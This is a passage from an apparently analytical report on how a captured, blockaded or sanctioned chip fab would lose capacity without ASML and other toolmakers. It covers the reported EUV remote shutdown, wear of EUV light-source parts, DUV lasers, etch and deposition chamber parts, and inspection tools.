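The shutdown that Bloomberg reported would not affect DUV, etching, deposition or inspection machines. TNW noted that ASML's embedded software controls all of its lithography systems, and Wu's remark covered any machine on a network, so a remote shutdown of DUV machines is conceivable. But none has been reported, so an estimate for Chinese DUV fabs should leave it out.

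An occupier would thus still have most of a fab. It could keep making older chips whose layers need no EUV, and it could try to make somewhat more advanced ones by multi-patterning, as SMIC does for its 7-nanometre chips. This would take time, because a chip designed for EUV needs new masks and a different sequence of steps before DUV machines can print it. For chips of the 5-nanometre generation and below, which include the most advanced AI processors, Gilli and colleagues see no current alternative to ASML's EUV machines. In the model, a shutdown should therefore end almost all of the fab's production of current AI chips but leave much of its capacity for older products.

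The shutdown belongs only in the scenario of a captured fab, since Taiwan's allies would want a blockaded one to keep running.

### Whether it would work in a war

Neither ASML nor any government has publicly demonstrated a remote shutdown. Stopping one machine under controlled conditions would be much easier than stopping every EUV machine in Taiwan during an invasion. Baazil and Koc put the number there at more than a hundred. If even a few kept working, the occupier would still have some EUV capacity and could concentrate its spare parts and best technicians on those machines.

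The connection might also fail. Fighting could damage communications cables or the fab's own network, and an invader who knew about the reported shutdown capability would have a reason to disconnect the fabs from outside networks early. The invader would lose little by doing so, since it could not expect remote support from ASML anyway.

Even with a working connection, someone would have to decide when to shut the machines down. If ASML did so at the first sign of an invasion, it would halt most of the world's supply of advanced chips, perhaps for an attack that never came or that Taiwan defeated. A TSMC executive said in May 2024 that the company made 99% of the world's AI accelerators (specialised AI processors), according to Bloomberg. If ASML waited until Chinese troops reached the fabs, the connection might already be gone. ASML would also be disabling its biggest EUV customer's equipment,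 and it could expect China to retaliate against its business there. The Dutch, American and Taiwanese governments might each want a say, and nothing public shows that they have agreed on who would decide.

A remote shutdown would disable the machines only if the mechanism works as ASML reportedly described it, the connection survives, someone gives the order in time, and the occupier cannot undo it. If, for illustration, each condition has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. An estimate for a captured fab should therefore calculate the decline twice, once with EUV capacity at zero from the first day and once with the machines running until they fail.

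## How EUV machines wear and what keeps them running

If nobody shuts the EUV machines down remotely, a captured or isolated fab can use them until they break. Bloomberg's sources expected the machines to break "quickly" without ASML's spare parts, the Bangkok Post reported. The sources did not say which parts would fail first, or whether "quickly" meant days or months.

ASML's conference talks provide much of the missing detail. The company spent years persuading chipmakers that its light source could withstand mass production, and during that time its engineers published wear rates, lifetimes and repair times. The best figures date from 2019 to 2021 and mostly cover the NXE:3400B and NXE:3400C. Fabs have since added the NXE:3600D and the current NXE:3800E, which prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the 3600D, according to ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

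To turn wear rates into numbers of parts, we can use an example fab that makes 60,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV layers. SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, gives roughly that number of layers for the 3-nanometre generation. The fab makes 1.2 million EUV exposures a month, counting one layer on one wafer as one exposure. If each machine makes 2,000 exposures a day, the fab needs 20 machines.

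### Laser and tin

The machine makes EUV light from tin because neither a lamp nor a laser can produce it directly. Fomenkov (2019) describes the process in an ASML talk, *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*. A carbon dioxide laser on the floor below sends its beam through four amplifiers and up into a vacuum vessel. There, a generator fires a stream of molten tin droplets, each about 27 micrometres across. A weak laser pulse spreads out each droplet, then a strong one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The NXE:3400B does this 50,000 times a second. The latest commercial sources do it 60,000 times, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

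*Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020), a study of ways to remove tin from mirrors, identifies three critical influences on how much of the time an EUV light source can run: the uptime of the laser, the lifetime of the droplet generator and the lifetime of the collector mirror.

TRUMPF has not published replacement intervals for the laser's parts, but its availability figure of more than 99% allows a rough estimate. One percent of a year is about 88 hours. If a typical stop lasted eight hours, a laser would need servicing up to 11 times a year, or about every five weeks. The 20 lasers in the example fab would then need to be serviced up to 220 times a year in total. ASML's staff can do more than 95% of this work alone, so TRUMPF's specialists would be needed at most 11 times a year, or about once a month. TRUMPF's head of laser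 service told Schilling that most of the work is preventive, so a laser would not necessarily stop when it missed its first service.

The last mirror that steers the laser beam is also inside the vessel, and *Induction of tin pest for cleaning tin-drop contaminated optics* (2017) lists it as one of the two optical parts most exposed to tin. Tin on this mirror would reduce the laser power that reaches the droplets.

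The droplet generator probably needs replacing more often than any other major part. Inside it, an inert gas pushes molten tin through a filter and a very fine nozzle, and vibrations break the jet into droplets. Dirt in the nozzle can make the stream drift, so the laser no longer hits the droplets squarely. The light then becomes unsteady, and eventually the machine has to stop.

Fomenkov reported that droplet generators in customers' fabs ran for more than 700 hours on average, or about 29 days. At that rate, the example fab would need about 20 new generators a month. It may need fewer, because refilling the tin and replacing the generator were separate jobs on the NXE:3400B, and some runs may have ended only because the tin ran out. The NXE:3400C can be refilled with tin while running. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions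 further improvements to the generator for the NXE:3800E. That machine's generators probably last longer than 700 hours, although they also have to produce more droplets each second.

### The collector mirror

The plasma scatters tin. A source that fires 50,000 droplets of this size every second uses about 300 grams of tin a day. The collector, a curved mirror about 65 centimetres across, sits close to the plasma and focuses its light into the rest of the machine.

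Very little tin is enough to spoil the collector. A layer of tin one nanometre thick absorbs about 10% of EUV light, according to *EUV optics lifetime* (van Kampen, 2016). Such a layer would weigh about two milligrams over the whole collector, less than a hundred-thousandth of the tin that the source uses in a day.

Hydrogen keeps most of the tin off the mirror. The vessel contains hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, which slows the fast tin ions from the plasma, and a steady flow carries tin vapour away from the mirror. The EUV light also splits some of the hydrogen molecules into single atoms. Four of these can combine with one tin atom on the mirror to form a gas, tin hydride, which the pumps remove. This keeps the mirror clean as long as tin does not arrive too fast. A cut-off fab could probably keep this process going, since both Taiwan and China produce hydrogen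 as a common industrial gas.

Hydrogen is poor at removing thick tin deposits. Tin that has built up on the vessel walls can melt and drip onto the collector, a mirror that faces upwards near the bottom of the vessel. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) rules out scraping the drops off, because this would probably damage the mirror's coating. A bad drip can therefore force a fab to replace a collector otherwise in good condition.

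The steady loss of reflectivity is easier to predict. ASML measures it per billion laser pulses. The mirror now wears much more slowly and takes much less time to swap.

| Machines | EUV power | Reflectivity lost per billion pulses | Firing time to lose 10% | Time to swap the collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B (history) | 80 watts | 0.6% | 4 days | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B (history) | 125 watts | 0.4% | 6 days | 50 hours |
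| NXE:3400B, 2019 | 250 watts | 0.15% | 15 days | 28 hours |
| Machines in the field, 2021 | 250 watts | 0.05% | 46 days | Under 8 hours on the NXE:3400C |

The first three rows and all the swap times come from Fomenkov. The 2021 wear rate comes from *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, Fred Chen's SemiWiki forum summary of a later ASML talk. The firing times assume continuous operation at 50,000 pulses a second. On the NXE:3300B, a collector lost a tenth of its reflectivity in less time than technicians needed to replace it.

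Collectors may last longer now. A paper abstract from SPIE, an international optics society, describes progress towards a lifetime of a trillion pulses, or more than six months of continuous firing at 60,000 pulses a second.

One participant in the forum discussion equated 46 days of firing with about 100,000 wafer exposures. On that basis, the example fab would use up 12 collectors a month if it replaced each one after a 10% loss.

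A fab without new collectors could keep running past that point. Another participant noted that it can move the wafer more slowly under the light, so that each chip still receives the full dose. A commercial fab replaces the collector early because lost output costs more than a new one, but a cut-off fab would accept slower machines. If the collector kept losing a tenth of its remaining reflectivity every 46 days, it would take about ten months of firing to lose half.

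This extrapolates far beyond ASML's published measurements. Tin also builds up unevenly, so an old collector may light the mask unevenly long before it reflects too little light. A large drip of tin could also ruin the collector at any time. Still, in the first months, the collector is more likely to slow a machine than to stop it.

### Mirrors, masks and stages

More mirrors carry the light from the collector to the mask and from the mask to the wafer. Van Kampen puts the total in a machine at about ten. If each reflected 1% less light, the machine's productivity would fall by about 10%. Five atomic layers of carbon or a fifth of a layer of tin would be enough to cause a 1% loss. EUV light breaks down traces of oil or plastic vapour in the vacuum, leaving carbon behind. It can also make traces of water oxidise the mirror surface.

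Fomenkov's repair times cover the collector and the droplet generator but not these other mirrors, which suggests that fabs rarely replace them. They probably last for years in a clean machine. The greater danger in a cut-off is a botched repair, because an air leak, or a substitute part that gives off vapour in the vacuum, could contaminate mirrors that only Zeiss can make.

The mask is a mirror, and dust is the main threat to it. A particle that lands in a critical spot prints a defect every time the machine uses the mask. A large AI processor can fill nearly the whole area that a mask prints at once, so one such particle could ruin every processor on every wafer until somebody noticed it.

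Fabs can protect a mask with a pellicle, a very thin membrane stretched in front of it. Fomenkov reported that pellicles survived at least 10,000 wafers at 250 watts, about five days of printing for a busy machine that used only one mask. Pellicles absorb some light, so TSMC uses some of its masks without them and removes the sources of dust instead. TSMC's *A Practitioner of Green Power* reports that the company reduced the particles falling on these masks from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to fewer than ten.

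TSMC also makes pellicles, and its designs last four times as long as earlier ones, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*. A fab that buys its pellicles could run short within weeks of a cut-off, but TSMC's Taiwanese fabs could continue as long as they had the staff and materials.

Two fast-moving stages hold the mask and the wafer, and their movements must stay synchronized to within a few atoms' width. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which the upper part of an NXE:3800E, which carries the mask stage, completed more than 50 million cycles without a problem. At 220 wafers an hour and 96 chip fields per wafer, the mask stage makes about 21,000 scans an hour. If one test cycle equals one scan, the test represented about 100 days of nonstop production. The stages can therefore probably run for at least a few months without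 mechanical trouble, but the test doesn't show how they perform after that.

### Why a running machine can print badly

Wear in the parts described so far mostly slows or stops a machine. Yield can fall even while a machine runs at full speed if the light dose, focus or overlay drifts. Overlay is how well a new layer lines up with the ones below it.

Each photon of EUV light carries a lot of energy, so even a normal dose contains few photons. In *High NA EUV*, another ASML talk, van Schoot (2022) counts about 1,000 photons for a contact hole 10 nanometres wide. The resist absorbs 300 of these, and about 100 determine where the edge of the hole forms. Chance alone makes a count of 100 vary by about 10%. If the dose falls, the count shrinks, its relative variation grows, and some holes do not open.

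A chip needs almost every hole to work. If a layer has ten billion holes and one in ten billion fails, only about 37% of chips will have no failed holes on that layer. The rest would need spare circuits to work. A small loss of image quality can greatly increase the failure rate. In van Schoot's simulations, the sharper image of the newer High-NA machines reduced defects in one pattern of holes about 10,000-fold, even with 30% less light.

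Machines normally correct the dose automatically. The NXE:3400B keeps about 10% of its light in reserve to even out fluctuations, and in a four-month test 99.9% of the chip fields received the right dose. An ageing collector or an unsteady droplet stream uses up this reserve, and the fab must then slow the machine down or accept more defects.

The NXE:3400B had to keep focus within 60 nanometres, which depends partly on how flat the wafer lies. A particle under the wafer, or wear on the clamp that holds it, can put a small area out of focus and spoil the same spot on wafer after wafer.

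Overlay, the alignment between successive layers, has the tightest limits. When two NXE:3800E machines print successive layers, ASML's specification allows a mismatch of only 0.9 nanometres, about the width of four silicon atoms. The limit for the NXE:3600D is 1.1 nanometres. Heat from the EUV light slightly distorts the mirrors and the mask during production, so the machine has to constantly measure and correct for the distortion. Gilli and colleagues list alignment, contamination, temperature and vibration among the many parameters where a small deviation reduces yield.

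If its machines' errors start to diverge, a cut-off fab can send each wafer back to the same machine for all its critical layers, so that the machine's own errors largely repeat and cancel out. This is fairly simple, but it lengthens queues, and when a machine breaks down, its half-finished wafers have to move to one that matches less well. The fab also needs working measuring machines to detect any drift.

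### Availability over the years

In the early 2010s, Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues at the light-source maker Cymer, which ASML later bought, reported that their sources were available up to 70% of the time. They attributed the improvement mainly to longer collector life. By 2019, according to Fomenkov, customers' 250-watt sources were available more than 85% of the time over 13 weeks, not counting time spent on upgrades.

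ASML then redesigned the vessel around the collector and the droplet generator, the two parts that required the most work. The NXE:3400C has separate doors for the collector and for other service, a continuous tin supply, and a laser beam that adjusts automatically, where technicians previously aligned it by hand. Replacing either part became three to four times faster. Availability ranged from 75% to 95% in mid-2021, according to Chen's summary, and averaged a little under 90% in 2022, according to SemiWiki.

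These figures are not fully comparable, because some cover only the light source and others the whole machine. The availability of NXE machines already in fabs was still among the main targets of ASML's research spending in 2025, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*.

The newest figures are for High-NA machines, which were available 84% of the time in July 2026. ASML wants to reach 90% in the last quarter of the year and 93% in the longer term (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). Only ten were running, and ASML gave them a great deal of attention and applied its experience of diagnosing and maintaining older models. Even with this support, the machines were out of use 16% of the time, so a fab that had to learn EUV maintenance without ASML would probably do considerably worse.

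Even at 90% availability, a machine is down for more than 36 days a year, so every EUV fab already plans for some machines being down. The working machines may also have some spare capacity. Chen's figures imply an average of about 1,250 wafers per machine per day in the second quarter of 2021, compared with a peak of 2,500. Some of the gap comes from research use and new machines still being set up, and leading fabs have probably closed part of it since. A fab that lost a few machines could run the others harder to limit the loss of output. This wouldn't reduce wear on parts for each wafer produced, because collectors wear with each pulse and a wafer needs the same number of pulses on any machine.

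### Who can do which jobs

A skilled chipmaker can do more than the routine maintenance that a joint service contract leaves to its technicians. Between 2019 and 2023, TSMC doubled the number of wafers each of its EUV machines printed per day. AnandTech attributes this to changes in dose and photoresist and to better pellicles, though faster machines from ASML probably account for some of the gain. *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC's changes also reduced unplanned downtime. A fab with such skilled staff could look after its masks and pellicles, keep the machines clean, adjust the process as the light weakened, and decide which wafers to run on which machine.

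Most repairs inside the machine also require ASML's tools, software and instructions. To fit a new collector, for example, technicians have to diagnose the problem, open the vessel, change the mirror, pump the air out again and bring the source back to full performance. ASML has made the physical work easier, partly by automating jobs that technicians used to do by hand. A crew with modest training may manage a swap if it can still run the software, but without access it may be worse off than it would have been with an older model.

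ASML organises its own engineers in layers. At the Arizona site where Edison Alameda works, first-line engineers at the machine handle ordinary faults, and second-line engineers who specialise in particular modules take over the problems they cannot solve. Alameda specialises in the positioning system, which includes the wafer and mask stages. He studies the machine's data remotely while colleagues work on it in the clean room. ASML reports that the local team resolves about 95% of issues and a regional network helps with the rest.

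If the same share applied in Taiwan, a blockaded fab whose ASML engineers stayed could deal with most faults as long as it had parts. TSMC's technicians might not be able to solve 95% of the problems by themselves, because the figure is for ASML's local employees, who can draw on its knowledge libraries and on colleagues in other countries. ASML says that diagnosing complex machines such as EUV still relies heavily on human expertise, even with AI tools. A captured fab would therefore depend on how many of ASML's Taiwanese staff an occupier could find and persuade or force to work.

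Fabs cannot do other jobs themselves, because these require the factories of ASML or its suppliers. Zeiss makes the projection mirrors, and TRUMPF rebuilds laser modules. A worn collector needs a specialised plant to strip some or all of its coating, which consists of many extremely thin layers, and redeposit it. According to the 2018 study of tin-drop cleaning, this is even more expensive and time-consuming than other cleaning methods.

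Researchers have tried a cheaper way to clean collectors. Very cold tin can turn into a brittle grey form, a change known as tin pest, and crumble off the surface. The 2020 study mentions a test in which a mirror sample recovered its EUV reflectance after the tin came off. An isolated fab might try this on its old collectors, but it would have to scale the method up from a sample to a large curved mirror it could not replace.

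### How soon trouble would start

The table shows estimates of when a single machine would first have problems if it ran nonstop and received no replacement parts after the cut-off. The estimates for the droplet generator and collector are based on ASML's measurements. The rest are inferences from availability figures and tests.

| Part | First trouble | Expected time after the cut-off | Confidence |
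|---|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator | Unsteady light, then a stop | 2 to 4 weeks on NXE:3400 models; perhaps 1 to 3 months on newer ones | Medium for NXE:3400 models, low for newer ones |
| Collector mirror | Output about 10% lower | 3 to 7 weeks, depending on its age at the cut-off | Medium |
| Collector mirror | Output about half of normal | 8 to 12 months, if no tin drips on it | Low |
| Pellicles | No replacements for worn ones | Weeks if the fab buys them; much later if it makes its own | Medium |
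| Drive laser | A stop that needs a part or specialist | 1 to 3 months | Low |
| Stages, sensors and electronics | A random fault, or drifting focus and overlay | Any time, most likely within a few months | Low |
| Projection mirrors | Less light or a distorted image | Years, unless a repair contaminates them | Low |

Bloomberg's sources were probably right if they meant a machine with no spare parts at all. At a cut-off, the droplet generators in a fab would be of all ages. If each lasted exactly 700 hours, half the machines would stop within about two weeks and all of them within a month. Even if newer generators last three times as long, the whole fab would lose EUV within about three months. The loss would be quick compared with the time it takes to make an AI processor, but not immediate.

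The claim is much weaker for a fab with a stock of parts. One spare droplet generator per machine would add about a month on the older models, and about 120 spares would give the example fab another half a year. The fab would need few collectors in that time if it accepted slower machines. Droplet generators and collectors wear at fairly predictable rates, so a chipmaker that expected a cut-off would know roughly how many to store.

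Random faults are harder to prepare for. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. Suppose 1,000 of them can each stop the machine, and each of these fails on average once in 100 years. The machine would still stop about ten times a year, usually because of a different part each time. ASML can cover such faults from a worldwide stock, but a single fab cannot store every part. Even in a well-stocked fab, some machines would therefore stop within months for lack of a part the fab had not stored. The fab could then take working parts from those machines to repair the others.

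## How DUV, etch, deposition and inspection tools decline

EUV machines could stop within weeks for lack of a single part, but they do only a small share of the work on each wafer. *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues, 2025) reports that making a chip takes 500 to 1,200 steps. Etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection machines do most of these steps, and DUV machines print most of the layers. An etching machine needs a new edge ring about as often as an older EUV machine needs a new droplet generator, so lithography may not fail first. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, so their decline depends entirely on these other tools.

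*A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) describes a computer model of a large fab, built by a team that included an Intel engineer. The model has 1,054 tools of 105 types, including 207 for lithography and 366 for dry etching, which uses plasma. Many etching machines have several chambers, the sealed vessels where plasma etches the wafer, and the model counts each chamber as a tool. A leading-edge fab would have a different mix of tools, but chipmakers rarely publish such figures for real ones.

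### DUV immersion machines

The light in a DUV immersion machine comes from a laser whose chamber holds a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine. Thousands of times a second, a high-voltage discharge between two electrodes makes the gas give off a pulse of ultraviolet light. Laser makers measure wear in pulses because each discharge erodes the electrodes slightly and the light gradually damages the windows and optics it passes through.

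Cymer used to service its immersion lasers every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy fab (Cymer, 2017). A new chamber and better optics extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, about ten months at the same rate of use. Cymer replaces several worn parts in one visit to minimize stoppages.

Cymer's rival Gigaphoton has published lifetimes for individual parts. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) gives 70 billion pulses for a redesigned chamber and 110 billion for the line-narrowing module, which keeps the light close to a single wavelength. At 4 billion pulses a month, the rate implied by Cymer's figures, the chamber would last about a year and a half and the module more than two years. Gigaphoton's newer lasers go 20% longer between replacements, according to *Contributing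 to sustainability delivers maximizing availability by the latest light source* (2023).

These intervals fit the experience of an industry veteran who writes under the pseudonym Graphien. In the 2024 article *Lithography*, Graphien reports that ASML's immersion machines often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part. The Dutch licences for parts seemed about to lapse at the time, and Graphien predicted that the affected machines in China would keep running well into 2025 and perhaps beyond, but that each would eventually become unusable without parts.

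A fab's lasers, like the droplet generators in its EUV machines, would be different ages when the cut-off began. If the fab had 40 immersion machines and each laser needed service every ten months, four would be due in the first month.

A DUV laser keeps working after a missed service, but its performance gradually declines. As its chamber ages, the laser generally needs a higher voltage to produce the same light, and its pulses become less steady. When the line-narrowing module deteriorates, the light spreads over more wavelengths, which the lenses focus at slightly different distances, so the image loses contrast. A fab can use a degraded laser for coarse layers and keep its best ones for the finest. It can also slow the wear by printing fewer wafers, since a laser wears only when it fires. Multi-patterning speeds up the wear because every extra exposure uses more pulses.

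The immersion hood holds a thin film of very pure water between the last lens and the moving wafer, constantly supplying fresh water and sucking the old water away. A worn or dirty hood can let bubbles distort the image or leave droplets that dry into marks on the resist, but the machine keeps printing in both cases.

The wafer table holds the wafer during exposure. As the table wears, the wafer lies less flat, and focus and overlay get worse. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, a master's thesis, describes how fabs replace worn tables on site. Some owners of ASML's older "dry" DUV machines, which print without water, buy tables from other suppliers, and ASML then loses track of when they swap them. So independent firms can make at least one precise part for the simpler machines. A table for immersion machines would be harder to make because it must also cope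 with the water.

A fab can do much of the routine calibration itself. *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method* (Padiy, Menchtchikov and Middlebrooks, 2011), a patent application for ASML, describes a method in which the machine prints a monitor wafer and software compares the result with a stored baseline, then corrects the drift. Nikon Precision sells automated calibration for its own lithography machines. ASML's design guidelines, published in the Dutch magazine Mikroniek (2023), also suggest giving sensors a second set of alignment marks, so the machine can switch to it when the first degrades. These measures can delay the need for a specialist by months.

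Routine checks can miss drift, however. Samudrala, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *Scanner baseliner monitoring and control in high volume manufacturing*, found they could identify drifting machines whose ordinary monitoring results were still within limits. Line widths can also drift, by different amounts in dense and sparse patterns. Laenens, Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Optical proximity stability control of ArF immersion clusters*, warn that once a fab has set up its process, any such drift lowers yield. Drift matters for AI chips even in a fab with EUV, because its immersion machines have to align their layers with the EUV layers beneath.

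### The chambers that etch and deposit

In a plasma etching chamber, the wafer lies on an electrostatic chuck, a plate that holds it by electric charge. Helium flows between the chuck and the wafer to carry away heat. An edge ring surrounds the wafer. In many designs, process gas enters from above through a showerhead, a plate with hundreds of fine holes. Radio-frequency generators supply the power to turn the gas into plasma, and pumps keep the pressure low and remove the waste. Many deposition chambers contain much the same parts. Etching chambers decline mainly through erosion, and deposition chambers mainly through the buildup of unwanted coatings.

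Engineers usually measure this wear in hours of radio-frequency power, because an idle chamber hardly wears. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning*, a guide from an American maker of etching machines, explains that fabs may also count wafers or the amount of material etched. It distinguishes dry cleaning, in which a plasma burns off deposits while the chamber stays closed, from wet cleaning, in which technicians open the chamber. A dry clean can be as simple as running an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every ten hours of use.

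A fab can keep dry cleaning its tools as long as it has gas, but wet cleaning also uses up parts such as seals and liners. In Hassoun and colleagues' model, etching, deposition and cleaning tools get a short maintenance stop every week, a longer one every month and the longest about once a quarter. Lam's practice looks similar, as one of its maintenance robots services 50 to 100 etching chambers that need attention every month, according to Notebookcheck's *Lam Research's Dextro robot brings 2x precision to semiconductor maintenance*.

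The table gives intervals for the main parts. The interval for edge rings comes from a Lam patent described below. The others are rough estimates because tool makers rarely publish lifetimes for those parts.

| Part | Likely interval | What happens if it stays in too long |
|---|---|---|
| Edge ring | About 300 hours of operation | The plasma etches the wafer's edge wrongly |
| Wall liners and covers | One to several months | Deposits flake off and fall on wafers |
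| Gas showerhead | Several months, longer with cleaning | Films or etched features become uneven |
| Vacuum pump | Half a year to two years between rebuilds | Pressure drifts, or the pump seizes |
| Electrostatic chuck | One to several years | Helium leaks, and the wafer overheats or slips |
| Radio-frequency generator | Several years, with random failures | The plasma becomes unstable or goes out |

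Edge rings wear out quickly, so a large fab needs many of them. In the model, the average etching chamber processes wafers about 74% of the time, or some 540 hours a month. If each ring lasts 300 hours, 366 chambers would use about 660 rings a month. Even if the fab replaced each ring only once a month, it would need 366 a month. An isolated fab with a few weeks' stock could therefore have trouble with its etchers as early as with its EUV machines.

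A fab under sanctions is in a better position because an edge ring is fairly simple, a precisely machined piece of silicon, quartz or ceramic. CoorsTek, a ceramics company rather than one of the large tool makers, sells rings and gas nozzles for etching chambers. UCT's *Cleaning* advertises cleaning and recoating of used chamber parts, including an automated check of the holes in showerheads. Both companies are American and might also have to obey a ban, but their business shows that the work can be done outside Lam's and Applied Materials' own factories.

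Chucks are harder to replace. A chuck has electrodes, and often heaters and gas channels, sealed inside a ceramic plate, and must hold every wafer with the same force and at the same temperature. Che's *Tech war* reports that the Chinese memory maker YMTC was looking for replacement chucks after Lam withdrew. Generators and pumps fall in between. They are complicated, but specialist firms such as TRUMPF for generators and Edwards and Ebara for pumps make them for many brands of machine.

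Deposition chambers have fewer substitutes. The model includes 150 of them in 21 types, or about seven of each. Many deposit one particular film, and the fab cannot easily move that job to a chamber built for another. Their showerheads can clog with the material they spread, so that a film grows thicker on one side of the wafer than on the other.

Cleaning machines work mostly with liquids. Their filters, valves, pumps and nozzles wear out, but ordinary industrial suppliers make many of these parts. A failed filter can release particles onto the wafers. The model has only about five polishing machines and four ion implanters of each type, so these tools could hold up a fab, though public discussion of sanctions rarely mentions them.

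### From a worn ring to a dead chip

Etching results drift even when the fab keeps the target conditions the same. *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses data from such runs, with the etched depth measured at 89 points on each wafer. The chamber's condition shifted slightly with each wafer in the batch, and the results drifted with it.

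Wear of the edge ring shows how such drift leads to defective chips. *Wear detection of consumable part in semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Richardson, 2018), a Lam patent, explains that the top of a new ring is level with the top of the wafer, so the plasma meets one continuous surface and etches evenly up to the rim. But the plasma erodes the ring, and the ring's top gradually sinks below the wafer's, leaving a step at the rim. The boundary of the plasma bends over this step, so ions hit the outermost part of the wafer at a slant.

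Holes near the wafer's edge then lean, or are too deep or too shallow. A contact hole that is too shallow leaves a transistor disconnected, and one that leans may touch the wrong wire. Chips at the edge fail first. The outer five millimetres of a standard 300-millimetre wafer make up only about 7% of its area, but a larger share of big chips, such as AI processors, extend into that strip, and a defect in one corner is enough to ruin such a chip.

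The 300 hours are a rule of thumb. Richardson notes that fabs often set the limit for the worst case, so technicians throw away many rings that still have some life left. A fab can also adjust the process to compensate for wear. Semiconductor Digest's *Lam Research takes uniformity control to the edge* describes a Lam technology that does this by tuning the plasma at the wafer's edge. A cut-off fab could probably make its stock of rings last considerably longer if it measured the wear and accepted some losses at the edge.

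The fab should not leave rings in use for too long. A badly damaged ring exposes the parts beneath it, including the chuck, to the plasma, according to another Lam patent, *Front opening ring pod* (Wong, Genetti and colleagues, 2018). The fab would then lose a chuck that it may be unable to replace, to save a ring that it could have bought elsewhere.

Erosion also produces dust, which can harm chips anywhere on the wafer. In an early case, Bhagvat, Cusack and Anderson (1997), in *Microcontamination control in a Lam 4400 plasma etcher*, found that fluorine in the plasma reacted with aluminium chamber parts and formed particles of aluminium fluoride. Particles that landed on a wafer shielded the silicon beneath them, so the plasma failed to cut the trench there. The fab had to clean the chamber after fewer than 500 wafers and scrapped up to 2.5% of wafers. Chambers now have tougher coatings,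 but smaller particles can ruin a chip because its features are much finer.

*Predicting Time-to-Failure of Plasma Etching Equipment using Machine Learning* (Jalali, Heistracher and colleagues, 2019) analyzes six months of data from etching chambers at the German chipmaker Infineon. A particle under the wafer can keep it from lying flat on the chuck, so helium leaks out and the flow rises. Above a set limit, the machine shuts down at once. Milder warnings became more frequent as a chamber ran, peaking shortly before it broke down. Engineers at a fab short of parts would thus often know which chambers were about to fail. They would also be tempted to loosen the limits to keep those chambers running, which would damage wafers.

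Fitting a new part does not immediately put things right. Wong and colleagues list what a trained technician has to do:

- take the machine out of production and flush out toxic residues
- open it and swap the part
- clean the chamber and pump it back down to a vacuum
- condition it for processing, which may mean etching test wafers, cutting them through and examining the cross-sections

According to Richardson, requalifying a chamber takes up to one or two days. A chamber that lost one or two days after every 300 hours of running would be down 7 to 14% of the time. Lam also sells systems that change rings without opening the chamber, which saves much of this time.

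New parts can also cause drift. A presentation at the 2024 Future Memory Storage conference describes wall liners coated with yttrium oxide, which reacts with fluorine when new and makes the etching rate unstable at first. Treating the liners with plasma beforehand steadies the rate but takes up to 12 hours. Lam told The Robot Report that technicians who tighten vacuum bolts by hand get up to 5% of them wrong, which can also upset the chamber's temperature. Lam had reason to stress the problem because it was promoting a robot that does the job, but a fab's own crews would probably make more such mistakes on jobs they had previously left to the toolmaker.

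### Inspection machines and hidden faults

Inspection and measuring machines rarely break down. In Hassoun and colleagues' model, they are available 96.5% of the time, and breakdowns account for only about a tenth of the remaining time, about 30 hours a year per machine. They aren't exposed to plasma, but their lamps and lasers dim, their detectors age, their stages wear, and they gradually lose accuracy unless someone recalibrates them.

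Technicians calibrate a measuring machine by checking it against a reference sample of known dimensions. Without this check, the machine can become inaccurate while appearing to work. If it starts to read every line as one nanometre wider than it is, the fab's control software changes the exposure to make the lines narrower. The measurements then return to their target, but every line is a nanometre too thin. As a defect inspection tool's light weakens, it detects fewer particles, so the chambers upstream appear to be getting cleaner.

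Price and Sutherland, two specialists at KLA, explain why small faults can harm a fab more than large ones. Engineers soon notice a disaster in one machine, but a slight rise in defects may continue for weeks and affect hundreds or thousands of lots, the batches of usually 25 wafers that travel through a fab together. In their illustration, a process with 1,000 steps normally yields 90%. Each small fault lowers yield by 2%, and with ten such faults coming and going over the same period, average yield falls to 80%. In the final tests, this would look like a general weakness in the process, and engineers could waste months on experiments to improve it.

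In the same illustration, better monitoring reduces the number of lots exposed to a fault from 40 to 2.5, or from about 1,000 wafers to about 60. KLA sells the machines that do this monitoring, so its staff had an interest in a striking example. But whatever the exact numbers, a fault affects more wafers when it takes longer to detect. A cut-off would make this problem worse because worn chambers would produce more small faults and inspection tools would find fewer of them.

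Price and Sutherland point out that routine maintenance sometimes fixes faults that nobody had noticed. A fab that services its tools less often to save parts therefore lets these faults run longer.

Fabs inspect only some of their wafers even in normal times. In the model, the fab checks 50 to 60% of lots for defects at the relevant steps in the first half of the process, and only 10% in the second half. If inspection tools became scarce, the fab would have to check even fewer. KLA (2018) warned makers of car chips that "maverick" wafers, which are damaged individually by a temporary fault, can easily go undetected when a fab inspects only a small sample.

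The fab could still make some checks. It could compare its measuring machines with one another, reserve the best one as a standard, keep sets of well-measured reference wafers, and cut up sample chips to examine under an electron microscope. Electrical tests at the end of the line would also reveal many faults, but late. If a test exposed a bad etching chamber six weeks after the fault began, and that chamber was one of 17 sharing the work in a fab making 60,000 wafers a month, about 4,900 wafers would already have passed through it.

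### Which tools would hold up the fab first

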